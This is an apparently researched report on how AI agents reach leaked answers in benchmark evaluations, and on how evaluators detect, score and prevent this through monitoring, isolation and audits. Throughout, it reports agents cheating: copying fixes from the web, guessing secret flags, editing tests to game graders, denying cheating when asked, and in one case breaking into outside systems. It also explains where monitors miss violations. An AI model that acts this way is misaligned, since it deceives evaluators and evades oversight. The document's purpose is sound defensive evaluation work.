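A gap between public and private scores can suggest that answers leaked, but an evaluator needs the record of a run to tell whether the agent looked one up. The evaluator can examine that record during the run or afterwards. Monitoring is the main defence when a task needs open access, and it can also reveal that a supposedly closed sandbox has a hole.

### What each kind of evidence can show

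Evaluators can use logs from the network and the file system, simple text searches, and reviewers who read the trajectory:

| Evidence | What it can establish | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Network log | Which servers the sandbox contacted, and when | What the agent read there |
| File-access log | Which files a program opened | Whether the contents affected the result |
| Address matching | That a forbidden address appears in the log | Whether the agent used the page, and what it found elsewhere |
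| Canary string | That marked test data reached the agent | Whether the agent saw an unmarked copy |
| Language model reading the trajectory | What the agent probably did, step by step | Whether the model read it correctly |
| Human review | Whether a flagged action broke the rules | What happened in runs nobody read |

Network and file logs don't depend on the agent's account of its work, but they are hard to interpret without the trajectory. If the traffic is encrypted, a network log may show only that the sandbox contacted GitHub, where the agent could have read documentation or copied the fix. A file-access log can show that a training script opened the test labels, but the script may only have counted the rows.

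A canary string gives clearer evidence. This marker should not occur anywhere else, so if it turns up in a tool's output, marked text almost certainly reached the agent. An evaluator who plants a different marker in each copy can also tell which copy leaked. A match doesn't prove intent, because an agent that searches a whole folder for a function name may print a marked line by accident. An agent may also read benchmark data without producing a match, since Han and colleagues found that many public copies of benchmarks lacked the marker.

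The agent's written reasoning can help explain an ambiguous action, but it may be incomplete or misleading. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's "monitorability has decreased" relative to GPT-5.6 Sol. Questioning the agent afterwards is also unreliable. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Frontier Model Evaluations Show They Cheat* (2026) reports that AISI's models did not consistently admit to cheating when asked.

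### PaperBench: searching the logs for forbidden addresses

*PaperBench* (2025) uses a simple monitor. The benchmark asks agents to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers by writing their own code. Agents may browse the internet, but each paper has a blocklist that includes the authors' code repository and any other replications online. The network does not enforce the list. Instead, a program searches the agent's logs after the run for the listed addresses and saves a few lines of context around each match. A person then decides whether the agent used the forbidden material.

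Human review matters because a match can occur without improper access. The agent's folder contains the paper, and many papers print the address of their code, so an agent could produce a match just by reading its instructions and the paper.

The reviewers found violations in 10 of 646 runs, or 1.5%, and set the score of each of those runs to zero. The true number could be higher, because the search could not detect copies of the code at addresses missing from the list. The agents were also weak by current standards. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average score in the main experiment, at 21.0%, and most of the other models often gave up early. Their low violation rate is therefore weak evidence of how often a stronger agent would look for the authors' code.

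### CAISI's transcript review

An address search cannot catch an agent that reads a newer version of a library through a package installer, because the package registry is a legitimate destination. In 2025, CAISI built a system that uses language models to review transcripts for cases like this.

CAISI deliberately had its reviewer models flag too much at first, for example every internet search, or every successful solution that differed from the expected one. Most of the flagged behaviour would be harmless, but CAISI preferred removing false alarms by hand to missing a type of behaviour altogether. People checked the flags and used what they learned to refine the criteria. The models returned message numbers so that people could go straight to the relevant step, and CAISI stored the human labels to test later versions of the system.

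CAISI also had several models review each transcript independently. When the models disagreed, the rule was often unclear, so CAISI rewrote it. In the final system, the combined verdicts give a graded level of confidence and reduce the effect of one model's occasional mistake.

Reviewers also needed information that was missing from the transcripts. They had trouble telling whether the agent had passed the task, so CAISI gave them the result. On hacking challenges, they mistook legitimate solutions for shortcuts because task designers hide the secret strings in many ways. Their reliability improved significantly once CAISI gave them the intended solution. CAISI also wrote a list of behaviours to flag for each benchmark, with examples of what should and should not count.

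CAISI then applied the system to logs it had collected for other purposes, and people validated every case of successful cheating that it reported:

| Benchmark | Behaviour | Confirmed cases |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench, 40 tasks | Solved the task with a secret string or walkthrough found online | GPT-5: 3; o3: 1 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 498 tasks | Read a newer version of the code | o3: 2 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 498 tasks | Passed the tests without a general fix | o4-mini: 5 |

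The last row describes grader gaming, which involved no outside information. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI reviewed one attempt per task by each of five models, or about 2,490 runs. Fewer than one run in a thousand involved improper data access. On Cybench, the number of attempts varied by model, so the four cases cannot be converted into a simple rate.

CAISI warns that its system may have missed cases and that the counts are what the current tool detected, not an absolute claim about any model. Human checkers removed false alarms from the counts but could not add violations that no reviewer model had flagged.

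Attempts to solve tasks in unintended ways were much more common than successes. All 14 models in one Cybench analysis tried at least once to guess a secret string, and some did so in most of their attempts, but no guess was correct. On SWE-bench Verified, all five models edited test files, which had no effect because the scorer restores the files before grading. Many of these attempts were not improper data access, but they show that a low count of successful cheating can be due to the scorer's design as much as the agent's behaviour.

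### Higher counts from 2026 models

CAISI's counts cover 2025 models. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) found far more cheating on Cybench with newer ones. The researchers, at the security company Dreadnode, gave 22 models a command line and web search tools and ran each on 23 medium-difficulty tasks. When the prompt had no rule against cheating, the agents passed 210 times and cheated in 78 of those passes (37.1%). All but one of the models cheated at least once.

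Their review had four stages:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each transcript and classified the agent's actions.
2. A program searched the transcript for suspicious patterns, such as a web query that named the hacking competition.
3. Where the program had found something that the model had not flagged, the model looked again at that action in context.
4. A person resolved the remaining disagreements and checked a selection of the other verdicts.

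Kouremetis and colleagues added the pattern search after reading several hundred transcripts by hand and finding that the model missed signs of cheating in long ones. But the pattern search often raised false alarms because it could not reliably tell cheating from legitimate attacks. For example, a command to read a secret file is cheating if the agent runs it on its own sandbox, but it is the goal of the exercise if the agent sends it to the target server as part of an attack. The model could usually tell the difference.

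The 37.1% figure is not directly comparable with CAISI's four cases. CAISI counted runs in which the agent solved the task with material it had found online. Kouremetis and colleagues counted a pass as cheated if the transcript contained any sign of an attempt, including a search for a walkthrough that may have returned nothing useful. Some of those agents may have gone on to solve the task themselves, so the researchers go too far in attributing the whole difference between the average pass rate (41.5%) and the average rate of clean solutions (26.1%) to cheating.

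Even so, definitions alone are unlikely to explain the rise. AISI found cheating in all of its capability evaluations in 2026. The Decoder reports a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4 in *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

### How often monitors are right

The number of violations that a monitor finds does not show how many it missed. To measure that, researchers need runs whose correct labels they already know. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) defines the two error rates as

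miss rate = missed violations / all violations

false-alarm rate = clean runs flagged / all clean runs

The hit rate, also called recall, is one minus the miss rate. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and it depends on both the monitor and how common violations are.

A monitor's hit rate means little without its false-alarm rate. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) inserted faults into correct runs of a simulated customer-support desk and asked a 14-billion-parameter language model to find them. When the model saw only the customer's request and the final reply, it appeared to catch between 34% and 76% of four types of fault. But these faults left the reply unchanged, so the model could not tell the faulty runs from the clean ones and must have flagged both equally often. When Mohammadi told the same model to check every step, it caught every fault of these four types and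 flagged none of 100 clean runs. With only 100 clean runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. The support desk was also simple and fully scripted, so a monitor would probably do worse on an open-ended research task.

Monitors have done much worse on harder material. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) introduces TRACE, a set of 517 coding trajectories. Claude Opus 4.5 generated the trajectories, and three software engineers checked them. Of the 517, 249 are clean and 268 contain reward hacks. Most of the hacks are forms of grader gaming, such as altering tests, but some involve leaked information or misuse of tools.

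The best model, GPT-5.2, had a "Detection Rate" of 45% when it judged each trajectory separately. The name is misleading, because the figure is a macro F1 score, not the percentage of hacks caught. F1 combines precision and recall for each class, hacked and clean, and the macro score averages the two results. A score of 45% is poor, since by the usual formula, flagging runs by coin toss would score about 50% on TRACE's mix of runs. Flagging nothing would score about 33%. Claude Opus 4.5 made no false accusations but missed most of the hacks.

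GPT-5.2's score rose to 63% when it read trajectories in groups and could compare them. Models were also better at naming the type of hack when most trajectories in the group contained no hacks, which is encouraging for evaluations where violations are rare. An evaluator who runs each task several times could give the monitor all the attempts together.

Using several reviewers, as CAISI does, helps most when their errors differ. Three of the best models agreed with one another on 90.9% of TRACE's trajectories although none was very accurate, which suggests that they often made the same mistakes. BAITBENCH's two judges may also have shared mistakes, so their high agreement does not show that they were right. Deshpande and colleagues also report that only 3.5% of clean runs were flagged by every model, but each model's own false-alarm rate may have been higher.

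TRACE's trajectories are only about 26 messages long. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin et al., 2026) tested monitors on much longer ones from machine-learning research tasks. Its benchmark, HackBench, has 169 trajectories, with a median of 264 commands and one hacking command per trajectory. The hacks include label leakage, such as adding the held-out test set to the training data. In 41 trajectories, the agents had cheated unprompted. In the other 128, the researchers used a language model to insert the hacks and adjust the later output to match.

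The monitor had to list the offending commands:

| Monitor | Share of offending commands found | Share of flagged commands that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 72.6% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.6% | 54.8% |
| Muse Wonder | 65.0% | 67.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 33.0% | 37.4% |

An evaluator who only needs to decide whether to disqualify a run has an easier job, because finding one of several offending commands is enough. The hit rate per run could therefore be higher than these figures. HackBench contains no clean runs, so it cannot be used to measure a false-alarm rate per run. It may also overstate how well monitors detect unprompted cheating. Li and colleagues found those cases by using GPT-5.6 Sol to screen a larger collection, so the benchmark is probably missing hacks that a strong monitor overlooks.

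### What the same error rates do in two evaluations

A monitor's error rates have very different consequences depending on how often agents cheat. Suppose, with invented rates, that a monitor catches 80% of violations and flags 2% of clean runs. An evaluator applies it to 1,000 runs, first when 2% contain a violation and then when half do:

| | 2% violations | 50% violations |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a violation | 20 | 500 |
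| Violations caught | 16 | 400 |
| Violations missed | 4 | 100 |
| Clean runs flagged | about 20 | 10 |
| Share of flags that are correct | about 44% | about 98% |

When violations are rare, an evaluator who automatically disqualifies every flagged run will disqualify more honest runs than dishonest ones. A person who reads the 36 flagged runs can clear the honest ones, but the four missed violations still count towards the score. If each of them turned a failure into a pass, they would raise the score by 0.4 percentage points.

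When half the runs contain a violation, almost every flag is correct, so automatic disqualification looks much safer. But the monitor, though no worse than before, misses 100 violations. These could inflate the score by 10 points, so the monitor no longer protects the result.

The first case also shows why CAISI began with overzealous reviewers. If a looser monitor caught 95% of the violations and flagged 10% of the clean runs, it would find 19 of the 20 violations and raise 98 false alarms. People would have to read 117 runs instead of 36, but if they judged each run correctly, only one violation would go undetected.

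The evaluator can estimate how many violations the monitor missed by having people read a random sample of the unflagged runs. In the second case, 100 of the 590 unflagged runs contain a violation, so a sample of 100 would include about 17 of them. In the first case, only 4 of the 964 unflagged runs do, and the chance that a sample of 100 would include none of them is nearly two in three. Sampling can therefore reveal that a monitor misses many violations, but it takes much more reading to show that it missed only a few.

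### Stopping, discarding, disqualifying and rerunning

An alarm during the run lets the evaluator stop the agent before it does further harm. This matters most when the agent can reach real systems, as in the AISI evaluation where security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor. But a live monitor has to judge an action before the agent's next steps make its purpose clear. An agent that opens a library's source code on GitHub may be trying to understand a function or looking for the fix. If the monitor stops the run by mistake, that attempt is lost, whereas an evaluator can clear a mistaken flag after the run.

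Live alarms therefore suit events that almost never have an innocent explanation, such as an outside connection from an offline sandbox or the appearance of a canary string from the label file. Decisions that depend on context can wait until the full trajectory is available.

Stopping a run still leaves the evaluator to decide how to score it. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, solves 40 honestly, passes 20 by looking up the answer and fails the other 40. Its raw score is 60%. The evaluator can then

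- discard the 20 flagged runs, which gives 40 out of 80, or 50%;
- disqualify them, which gives 40 out of 100, or 40%; or
- rerun them with the answers out of reach, which gives between 40% and 60%, depending on how many the agent can solve itself.

Discarding flagged runs assumes that the agent would have done as well on those tasks as on the rest. That is doubtful if agents tend to look up answers to the tasks they find hardest. CAISI suggests discarding flagged runs when violations are rare, in which case the choice hardly affects the score. When violations are common, it suggests making the check part of the scoring, so that a violation counts as an automatic failure. PostTrainBench's judge works similarly but resets the score to that of the untrained model.

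Disqualification can greatly understate an agent's ability. In the study by Kouremetis and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 of the 23 tasks when the prompt had no rule against cheating, but only 8 of those passes were clean. When the prompt told it not to search for solutions or read the secret string from the sandbox, it passed 20 tasks, all cleanly. Disqualification would have given it 8 out of 23 in the first condition, although it could solve most of the tasks honestly. Each condition had only one run per task, and the researchers estimate that chance alone could shift a model's result by about four tasks, but the number of clean passes differed by 12.

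Disqualification can also remove credit for honest work in the same run. PaperBench grades each paper on many small requirements, so a score of zero removes credit for the parts the agent wrote itself as well as anything it copied. This may be a reasonable penalty, but the score no longer measures how much of the paper the agent could reproduce.

A rerun gives a better estimate of an agent's ability if the evaluator first closes the route the agent used to reach the data. Otherwise the agent may cheat again, and rerunning the test until it doesn't gives it more attempts than other agents had.

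### The case against relying on detection

Wang and colleagues argue in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* that benchmarks should be secure by design. They call detectors of reward hacking "gullible and unreliable", and also cite TRACE's finding that detection is still far from reliable. They object that a monitor can act only after an agent has exploited a flaw, and that it adds a cost to every run.

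An alternative is BenchJack, a coding agent that audits a benchmark before anyone uses it. It maps how the benchmark runs and scores its tasks, looks for eight types of flaw, including answers that the tested agent can reach and unnecessary internet access, and then tries to build a working exploit. Its exploits achieved near-perfect scores on 9 of 10 popular benchmarks without solving any task. A second version alternates between attacking a benchmark and repairing it. On four benchmarks without fatal design flaws, it reduced the share of tasks that BenchJack could exploit from nearly 100% to under 10%.

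These results show what an agent could do to a benchmark, while CAISI's review shows how often agents do it. Because the review started from what agents had actually tried, it also found problems that an auditor might not have looked for. CAISI used the findings both to correct scores and to close routes to improper access, by taking its coding evaluations offline and rewriting its prompts.

The evidence that detectors are unreliable applies only partly to CAISI's system. The models in TRACE did not receive the list of hack types or, as far as Deshpande and colleagues describe the test, the intended solution to each task, and no person checked their verdicts. CAISI provided both kinds of information and had people check the verdicts. But CAISI has not published a hit rate for its system, so its advantage over the monitors in TRACE is plausible but unmeasured.

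The delay in monitoring matters more in some cases than in others. An evaluator can correct a benchmark score at any time before publishing it. A developer who uses the score as a training reward has less time, because rewarding a missed violation teaches the model to repeat it. If the agent breaks into another organisation's computers, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, a later review cannot undo the damage.

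The objection about cost is strongest for large evaluations. The runs that Kouremetis and colleagues reviewed averaged about 3.7 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and an evaluator has to pay for monitoring again with each new model. An audit costs roughly the same however many agents later take the test. But CAISI found that newer models may discover new ways to cheat, so an audit can go out of date. An audit also cannot remove answers from the public web, so if the task requires open access, someone still has to check what the agent looked up.

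## Comparing isolation and monitoring on the same tasks

In 2026, Cursor used both defences on the same model and benchmark. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports that the company had an auditing agent read 731 trajectories of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, then reran the benchmark with the answers inaccessible to the model. The two methods gave very different scores.

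### Cursor's audit and rerun

The auditor read each problem statement and the full trajectory, but was not told whether the run had passed. It classified each run by whether the agent had retrieved a known fix or worked one out, and labelled 63% of the successful runs as retrieved.

In 57% of the 731 runs, Opus 4.8 found the merged fix or the corrected file on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it took the fix from the repository history. Both percentages are of all runs, including failures, so they don't add up to the 63%.

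Some agents searched for a fix because they saw signs in the sandbox that one existed. One SWE-bench Multilingual task used a 2019 bug in jq, a program for processing data files. The copy of jq installed in the sandbox was newer than the fix, so the agent could not reproduce the bug. It concluded that somebody had already fixed the bug and searched for the solution. In another run, an agent found a copy of SWE-bench online that included the hidden tests and the official fix.

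For the rerun, Cursor replaced each repository's history with a single commit and let agents reach only package registries. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

### Differences between models

Opus 4.6, an older model, lost less than one point on SWE-Bench Pro. Cursor also ran SWE-bench Multilingual under both conditions, with these results for six of the 18 configurations that Jain lists:

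| Model and reasoning effort | Standard | Sealed | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, maximum | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 |
| Opus 4.7, maximum | 84.80% | 80.47% | 4.3 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 79.00% | 75.20% | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 77.80% | 74.40% | 3.4 |
| Opus 4.6, maximum | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 |

Sealing the answers changes the ranking. Composer 2.5 leads Opus 4.6 by 2.8 points in the standard setting but trails it by 4.5 points in the sealed one. Sealing also reduces the apparent progress between model versions, with Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 4.6 dropping from 14.8 points to 6.0.

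Opus 4.8 lost more points at higher effort, with a drop of 8 to 9 at its two highest settings and 4 to 5 at the lower three. Jain also reports that agents tried to retrieve fixes more often when the prompt told them to keep working without stopping, so another evaluator could get a different gap from the same model.

Cursor has a commercial interest in these results. It sells Composer 2.5, which competes with the other models it tested, and it runs a private benchmark, CursorBench, which Jain presents as an example of a better design. But Composer 2.5's score fell the most on SWE-Bench Pro, and Jain says Cursor does not consider the model's standard score reliable. The auditor is harder to trust because Jain gives no error rate for it.

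### Independent evidence

In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) also found high rates of cheating on SWE-Bench Pro, which their employer, Scale AI, helped create. One language model judged each passing run, a second challenged the verdict, and a third settled disagreements. The researchers counted a violation only if the trajectory showed how the agent had bypassed the task, that it had chosen to do so, and that the bypass was relevant to the grade. The models' final verdicts matched those of two human reviewers on all 31 sampled runs where the reviewers agreed with each other.

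Luo and colleagues compared models from the same developer on tasks that those models had passed, and counted a task if any passing attempt contained a violation:

| Developer | Earlier model | Peak | Latest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7: 24% | Fable 5: 73% | Fable 5.1: 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

The peaks are close to Cursor's 63%, but Jain's conclusions that newer models cheat far more and that GPT models do not show the same escalation now look outdated. Cheating rose steeply with GPT-5.6 Sol, released after his tests, and fell steeply with the latest models from both developers. Luo and colleagues caution that the runs had different network and history settings, which may explain part of these changes.

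Other studies confirm that the rate depends heavily on the model. Liu and Han (2026) report in *What Does a Harness Buy?* that 71% of their early runs with DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the official fix from GitHub when the web was open. They discarded those runs and closed the network. By contrast, Dan and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 runs (5%) on their revised SWE-Bench Pro, and downloaded the task's own repository in 25 of those 32.

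*Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026), a paper on a benchmark for comparing agent software, reports a separate test of eight models on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Multilingual, before and after later commits were removed. No model scored higher afterwards. Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 points, Kimi 2.6 lost 5.0 and Qwen 3.6-flash lost 2.0. Cursor found smaller drops for Opus 4.7 on SWE-bench Multilingual, between 1.6 and 5.1 points, although it also restricted the network. The two tests used different agent software, and each *Claw-SWE-Bench* figure comes from a single run, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

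### Why disqualification and isolation disagree

Cursor published the share of retrieved fixes and the sealed score, but did not combine them. If the 63% applies to the run that scored 87.1%, the counts are approximately:

- 637 of the 731 tasks solved in the standard setting;
- 401 of those solutions retrieved, and 236 not; and
- 534 tasks solved in the sealed setting.

An evaluator could turn these counts into any of four scores:

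| Treatment of the retrieved fixes | Score |
|---|---|
| Count them as successes | 87.1% |
| Disqualify them | about 32% |
| Leave those tasks out | about 72% |
| Put the answers out of reach and rerun | 73.0% |

The disqualified score is how often the agent passed without retrieving a fix, and the sealed score is how often it passes when it can't retrieve one. The two scores differ by about 41 points because an agent that copies a fix may also be able to write one.

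The counts give an estimate of how often the agent could solve a task without the fix it had earlier retrieved. If the agent again solved all 236 unflagged tasks in the sealed run, and none of the 94 it had failed before, then the remaining 534 − 236 = 298 solutions were for tasks where it had earlier retrieved the fix. There were 401 such tasks, so it solved about three quarters of them.

Neither assumption is quite right, because an agent rarely solves exactly the same tasks twice. In the sealed run, it must have solved more than 298 of the retrieved tasks if it failed some of the 236, and fewer if it solved some of the 94 it had failed before. Even if it solved all 94, it must also have solved at least 204 of the 401 retrieved tasks (51%). This minimum depends on the auditor's verdicts, because a wrongly flagged run puts a task in the wrong group.

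Results from other tests suggest that blocking leaks turns few failures into passes. In *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, a separate revision of the benchmark that Dan and colleagues cite, blocking leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and only 15 of its failures into passes. The estimate of three quarters is also close to the 68% of copied solutions that held up when Dan and colleagues blocked GitHub.

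Leaving out the tasks where the agent looked up a fix gives nearly the same score as the rerun. The agent apparently did about as well on those tasks in the rerun as on the others, so it was not looking up fixes only for tasks it found too hard. If a model searched only when stuck, the two scores would differ much more.

Some of the 298 solutions could also be fixes that Opus 4.8 remembered from training, which isolation does not prevent.

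### The corrected BrowseComp scores

Anthropic applied both kinds of correction to the web-research benchmark BrowseComp. The task is impossible without network access, so Anthropic looked for violations in the finished runs. In March 2026, Anthropic added corrections to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 based on an improved cheating detector.

In the multi-agent version, where several agents work on a question together, the detector flagged 11 answers. Anthropic added the leaking pages to its blocklist and reran those questions. Eight answers were still correct, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

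In the single-agent version, the improved detector flagged three answers that the original had missed. Anthropic marked them as wrong without a rerun, and the score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%. The multi-agent score also fell by 0.24 percentage points, although the detector flagged almost four times as many answers in that version.

The three lost answers therefore lowered the score by 0.24 points. Disqualifying all 11 multi-agent answers would have lowered it by about 0.9 points, to about 85.9%. Conversely, a rerun might have restored some of the three single-agent answers.

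Eight out of 11 is also about three quarters, but the sample is so small that the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 43% to 90%. The rerun blocked only the leaks that Anthropic knew about, so an agent could have found the same answer on another page. Anthropic rechecked only the highest-scoring single-agent configuration, so the other single-agent scores may still include answers the original detector missed.

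### What a fall under isolation includes

Isolation is less harsh than disqualification, but the drop in score has several possible causes. Cursor's sealed agents could not open GitHub to copy a fix, and they also could not read documentation, look up an error message or check why someone had written a line of code. Jain therefore treats the difference in scores as a proxy for the effect of closing the leaks.

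Broken tools can also cause part of the fall. Liu and Han found that OpenCode, a popular coding agent, downloads a file-search program the first time it needs one. The download fails offline, so they installed the program beforehand. An evaluator who overlooked this would wrongly attribute failures caused by the missing program to the agent's loss of access to the answers.

Other errors make the fall in scores too small. Cursor left package registries open, so newer releases may still have leaked some fixes. Luo and colleagues note that Cursor measured the change in scores, whereas they audited fresh runs after repairing a task, which can reveal whether agents have found another route to the answer. *Code Isn't Memory* (2026), a study of code-search tools for agents, shows why such audits are useful. The study deleted the fixing commit and everything after it, and checked that the deletion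 had worked. An audit of 386 runs still found five in which the agent had opened an earlier commit that changed one of the same files as the fix.

Opus 4.6 lost less than a point on each of Cursor's two benchmarks, so it either got little help from the web and the history or could do without it. This suggests that the loss of legitimate help was a minor factor. The same may not be true of Opus 4.8, because a more capable agent may make better use of documentation.

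### Paired runs with a private control

An evaluator can separate lost answers from lost legitimate help by running the same agent on private tasks too. The fixes for these tasks must never have been online, and the evaluator must remove them from the task files in both conditions. Opening the network then gives the agent documentation and other ordinary help, but no answers. On public tasks, it gives the agent both. The inflation is the difference between the two gaps:

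inflation = (open − closed on public tasks) − (open − closed on private tasks)

The sealed condition should be identical for the public and private tasks. An evaluator who also removes past commits from the public tasks, as Cursor did, has to remove them from the private tasks too.

Here is the calculation with Cursor's public scores for Opus 4.8 and invented private scores:

| | Open | Closed | Gap |
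|---|---|---|---|
| Public tasks (Cursor) | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 points |
| Private tasks (invented) | 60% | 56% | 4 points |

The estimated inflation is 14.1 − 4 = 10.1 points. If the agent could have used everything on the web except the published fixes, it would have scored about 77.0% on the public tasks. The sealed score of 73.0% would understate that by 4 points.

### Noise and differences in difficulty

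Scores change from run to run even when the evaluator changes nothing. Liu and Han reran one model on about 445 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and found that 6 to 8% of the tasks changed from pass to fail or the reverse. They calculate that a test of this size would detect a true difference of 5 points 80% of the time. Most of the drops in Cursor's list are smaller than that, so any one of them could be due to chance. But all 18 configurations scored lower in the sealed setting, which would very rarely happen by chance.

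The control adds noise of its own, because the estimate now depends on two gaps. For one set of *n* tasks, let *d* be the share whose result differs between the open and closed runs, and *g* the gap as a fraction. The standard error of the gap is approximately

√((*d* − *g*²) / *n*)

Suppose that 20% of the 731 public results differ with and without open access. Suppose also that, of 100 private tasks, the agent solves seven only with open access and three only without it. The standard errors are then about 1.6 points for the public gap and 3.1 for the private one. Their combined standard error, the square root of the sum of their squares, is 3.5 points. The 95% interval for the inflation runs from about 3 to 17 points, so the evaluator would know the score was inflated but not precisely by how much. With 400 private tasks and the same rates, the interval would narrow to about 6 to 14 points.

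The calculation also assumes that legitimate help adds the same number of points on both sets. In the example, open access lets the agent solve a net 4 of every 44 private tasks that it fails when sealed off, or about 9%. The agent fails only 27% of the public tasks when sealed off. If legitimate help let it solve 9% of those, it would gain 2.5 points, and the estimated inflation would be 11.6 points instead of 10.1. An evaluator can report both figures, or choose private tasks on which the agent's sealed score is close to its public one.

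The two sets of tasks should be similar in languages, libraries and kinds of work as well as difficulty, so that the web is equally useful for both. A company's private code may depend on internal libraries that have no public documentation, so open access would help less than it does with a popular open-source project. The private gap would then be too small and the inflation estimate too high.

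CursorBench would be a poor match for SWE-Bench Pro. Epoch AI describes CursorBench's tasks as ambiguous, drawn from real sessions in Cursor's editor, and including planning and code review as well as bug fixing. SWE-Bench Pro's private commercial tasks are closer in form to its public ones, though probably harder.

*GameLogicBench* (Che, Ge and colleagues, 2026) came close to running such a control. It has 72 programming tasks in Godot, a free game engine. In 23 of the tasks, the agent works in a real project, usually a public one, and the other 49 use small games made for the benchmark. Che, Ge and colleagues tested five combinations of model and agent software on the 23 project tasks, both with the network open and with it closed. Four of the five retrieved the original source code, and all four scored higher with the network open.

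Che and colleagues did not run the other 49 tasks with the network open, so they cannot tell how much of the increase came from ordinary web access. Those tasks could have served as a control if their solutions were not online, although they are much smaller and easier than the project tasks. The comparison is also noisy, because one task out of 23 is worth 4.3 points. When Che and colleagues repeated sealed runs on all 72 tasks, the scores had a standard deviation of about 4 points, and it would probably be larger on 23 tasks.

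## Choosing and combining defences for a given evaluation

No single defence closes every route to the answers, so most evaluations need several. After writing the access specification, an evaluator can choose among them by answering four questions:

1. Is the answer public? If it has never been online, the agent can keep ordinary web access, and the evaluator only has to keep the answer out of the sandbox.
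2. Does the task need the live web? If not, the evaluator can close the network and supply packages and documents locally. If it does, the evaluator has to block known copies of the answer and monitor the rest.
3. How able is the agent to get round limits? A filter in the search tool may hold a weak agent. A strong one needs limits outside the sandbox and as few reachable services as possible.
4. What rests on the score? A team comparing two of its own prompts can tolerate a few missed violations. A public ranking or a decision about a dangerous ability justifies human review and reruns.

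The hardest combination is a public answer and a task that needs the live web, because the evaluator then depends heavily on a monitor.

Evaluators can't know how well an agent gets round limits until they test it. A pilot run with the strongest agent, including a review of its failed attempts, is a better guide than results from older models. If the agent might attack the sandbox itself, as OpenAI's agents did to reach Hugging Face, the evaluator can install every package beforehand and remove the package service.

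How the score will be used also determines which error matters more. A safety team should not rely on disqualification alone, and a developer who uses the score as a training reward should put prevention first.

### The defences compared

| Defence | Routes closed | Routes left open | Effect on realism | Running cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline sandbox | Web, code hosts, registries | Local files, memory | Large if the work needs the web | Low after set-up | Somebody leaves a connection open |
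| Allowlist or frozen mirror | All unlisted sites | Answers on listed sites | Moderate | Upkeep of the list or packages | A newer release contains the fix |
| Blocklist | Known copies of the answers | Unknown copies | Small | Constant updating | A copy appears at a new address |
| Fixed document collection | The live web | Leaks in the saved pages | Moderate | High to build, low to run | A useful source is missing |
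| Cleaned repository | Later commits, leftover files | Web, memory | Small if past commits stay | Low | A tag or package copy survives |
| Hidden test set | Direct reading of the labels | Public copies, repeated scoring | Little or none | Low | The agent downloads the same questions elsewhere |
| Private tasks | Published and memorised answers | Answers left in the sandbox | Small | High, for expert authors | The tasks leak, or are too few |
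| Monitoring | None | All | Little or none | Rises with every run | The monitor misses violations |

Evaluators should hide the labels and protect the scorer in every test. This makes a test only slightly less realistic, if at all, because honest work never requires the agent to read the labels or change the scorer. The choice of other defences depends on the task.

### Three views of the right defence

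Wang and colleagues, who built the auditing agent BenchJack, want developers to make benchmarks secure by design, before any agent runs them. CAISI also closes loopholes, but says there is "no one-size-fits-all solution" because the drawbacks of each fix depend on the benchmark and the kind of cheating.

Cursor prefers tasks from private repositories, where agents can use their tools as they would at work. Jain recommends the sealed harness only for benchmarks built from old public code. He adds that some evaluations test how well an agent uses the environment around a real codebase, so broad access may be part of the task.

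These views conflict less than they seem to, since even the BenchJack checklist allows a task to keep access to the internet hosts it needs. The main disagreement is over how far to trust monitors. Wang and colleagues consider them unreliable, while CAISI is willing to build them into the scoring.

Secure design is clearly the better choice for labels and scorers. For network access, CAISI's position fits the evidence better, since a task like PostTrainBench would lose much of its content offline. Private tasks avoid much of this trade-off, but they are expensive and hard for outsiders to check.

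### Auditing the benchmark before the run

Wang and colleagues derived eight classes of flaw from past incidents:

- the agent and the scorer share an environment;
- the agent can reach the answers;
- the scorer executes code that the agent supplied;
- the agent's answer can pass instructions to a language-model judge;
- the scorer accepts loose text matches;
- the scoring logic omits a necessary check;
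- the scorer trusts output that the agent could have altered; and
- the agent has permissions that the task does not require.

One checklist for benchmark developers has 30 yes-or-no questions about isolation, input handling, language-model judges, scoring, evaluation logic, sandbox permissions and adversarial testing. One of its easiest checks is to run an agent that submits empty responses. Any task on which this agent scores above zero has a flaw.

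BenchJack automates the audit. In May 2026, Wang and colleagues reported that it had found 219 distinct flaws in ten benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench and the web-navigation test WebArena. Most affected either a single task or a whole benchmark.

A single round of repairs stopped almost all the original exploits, but a second audit often found new ones. The repairs cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half in only four benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable. Wang and colleagues blame designs that connect the agent and the scorer too closely for a patch to separate them.

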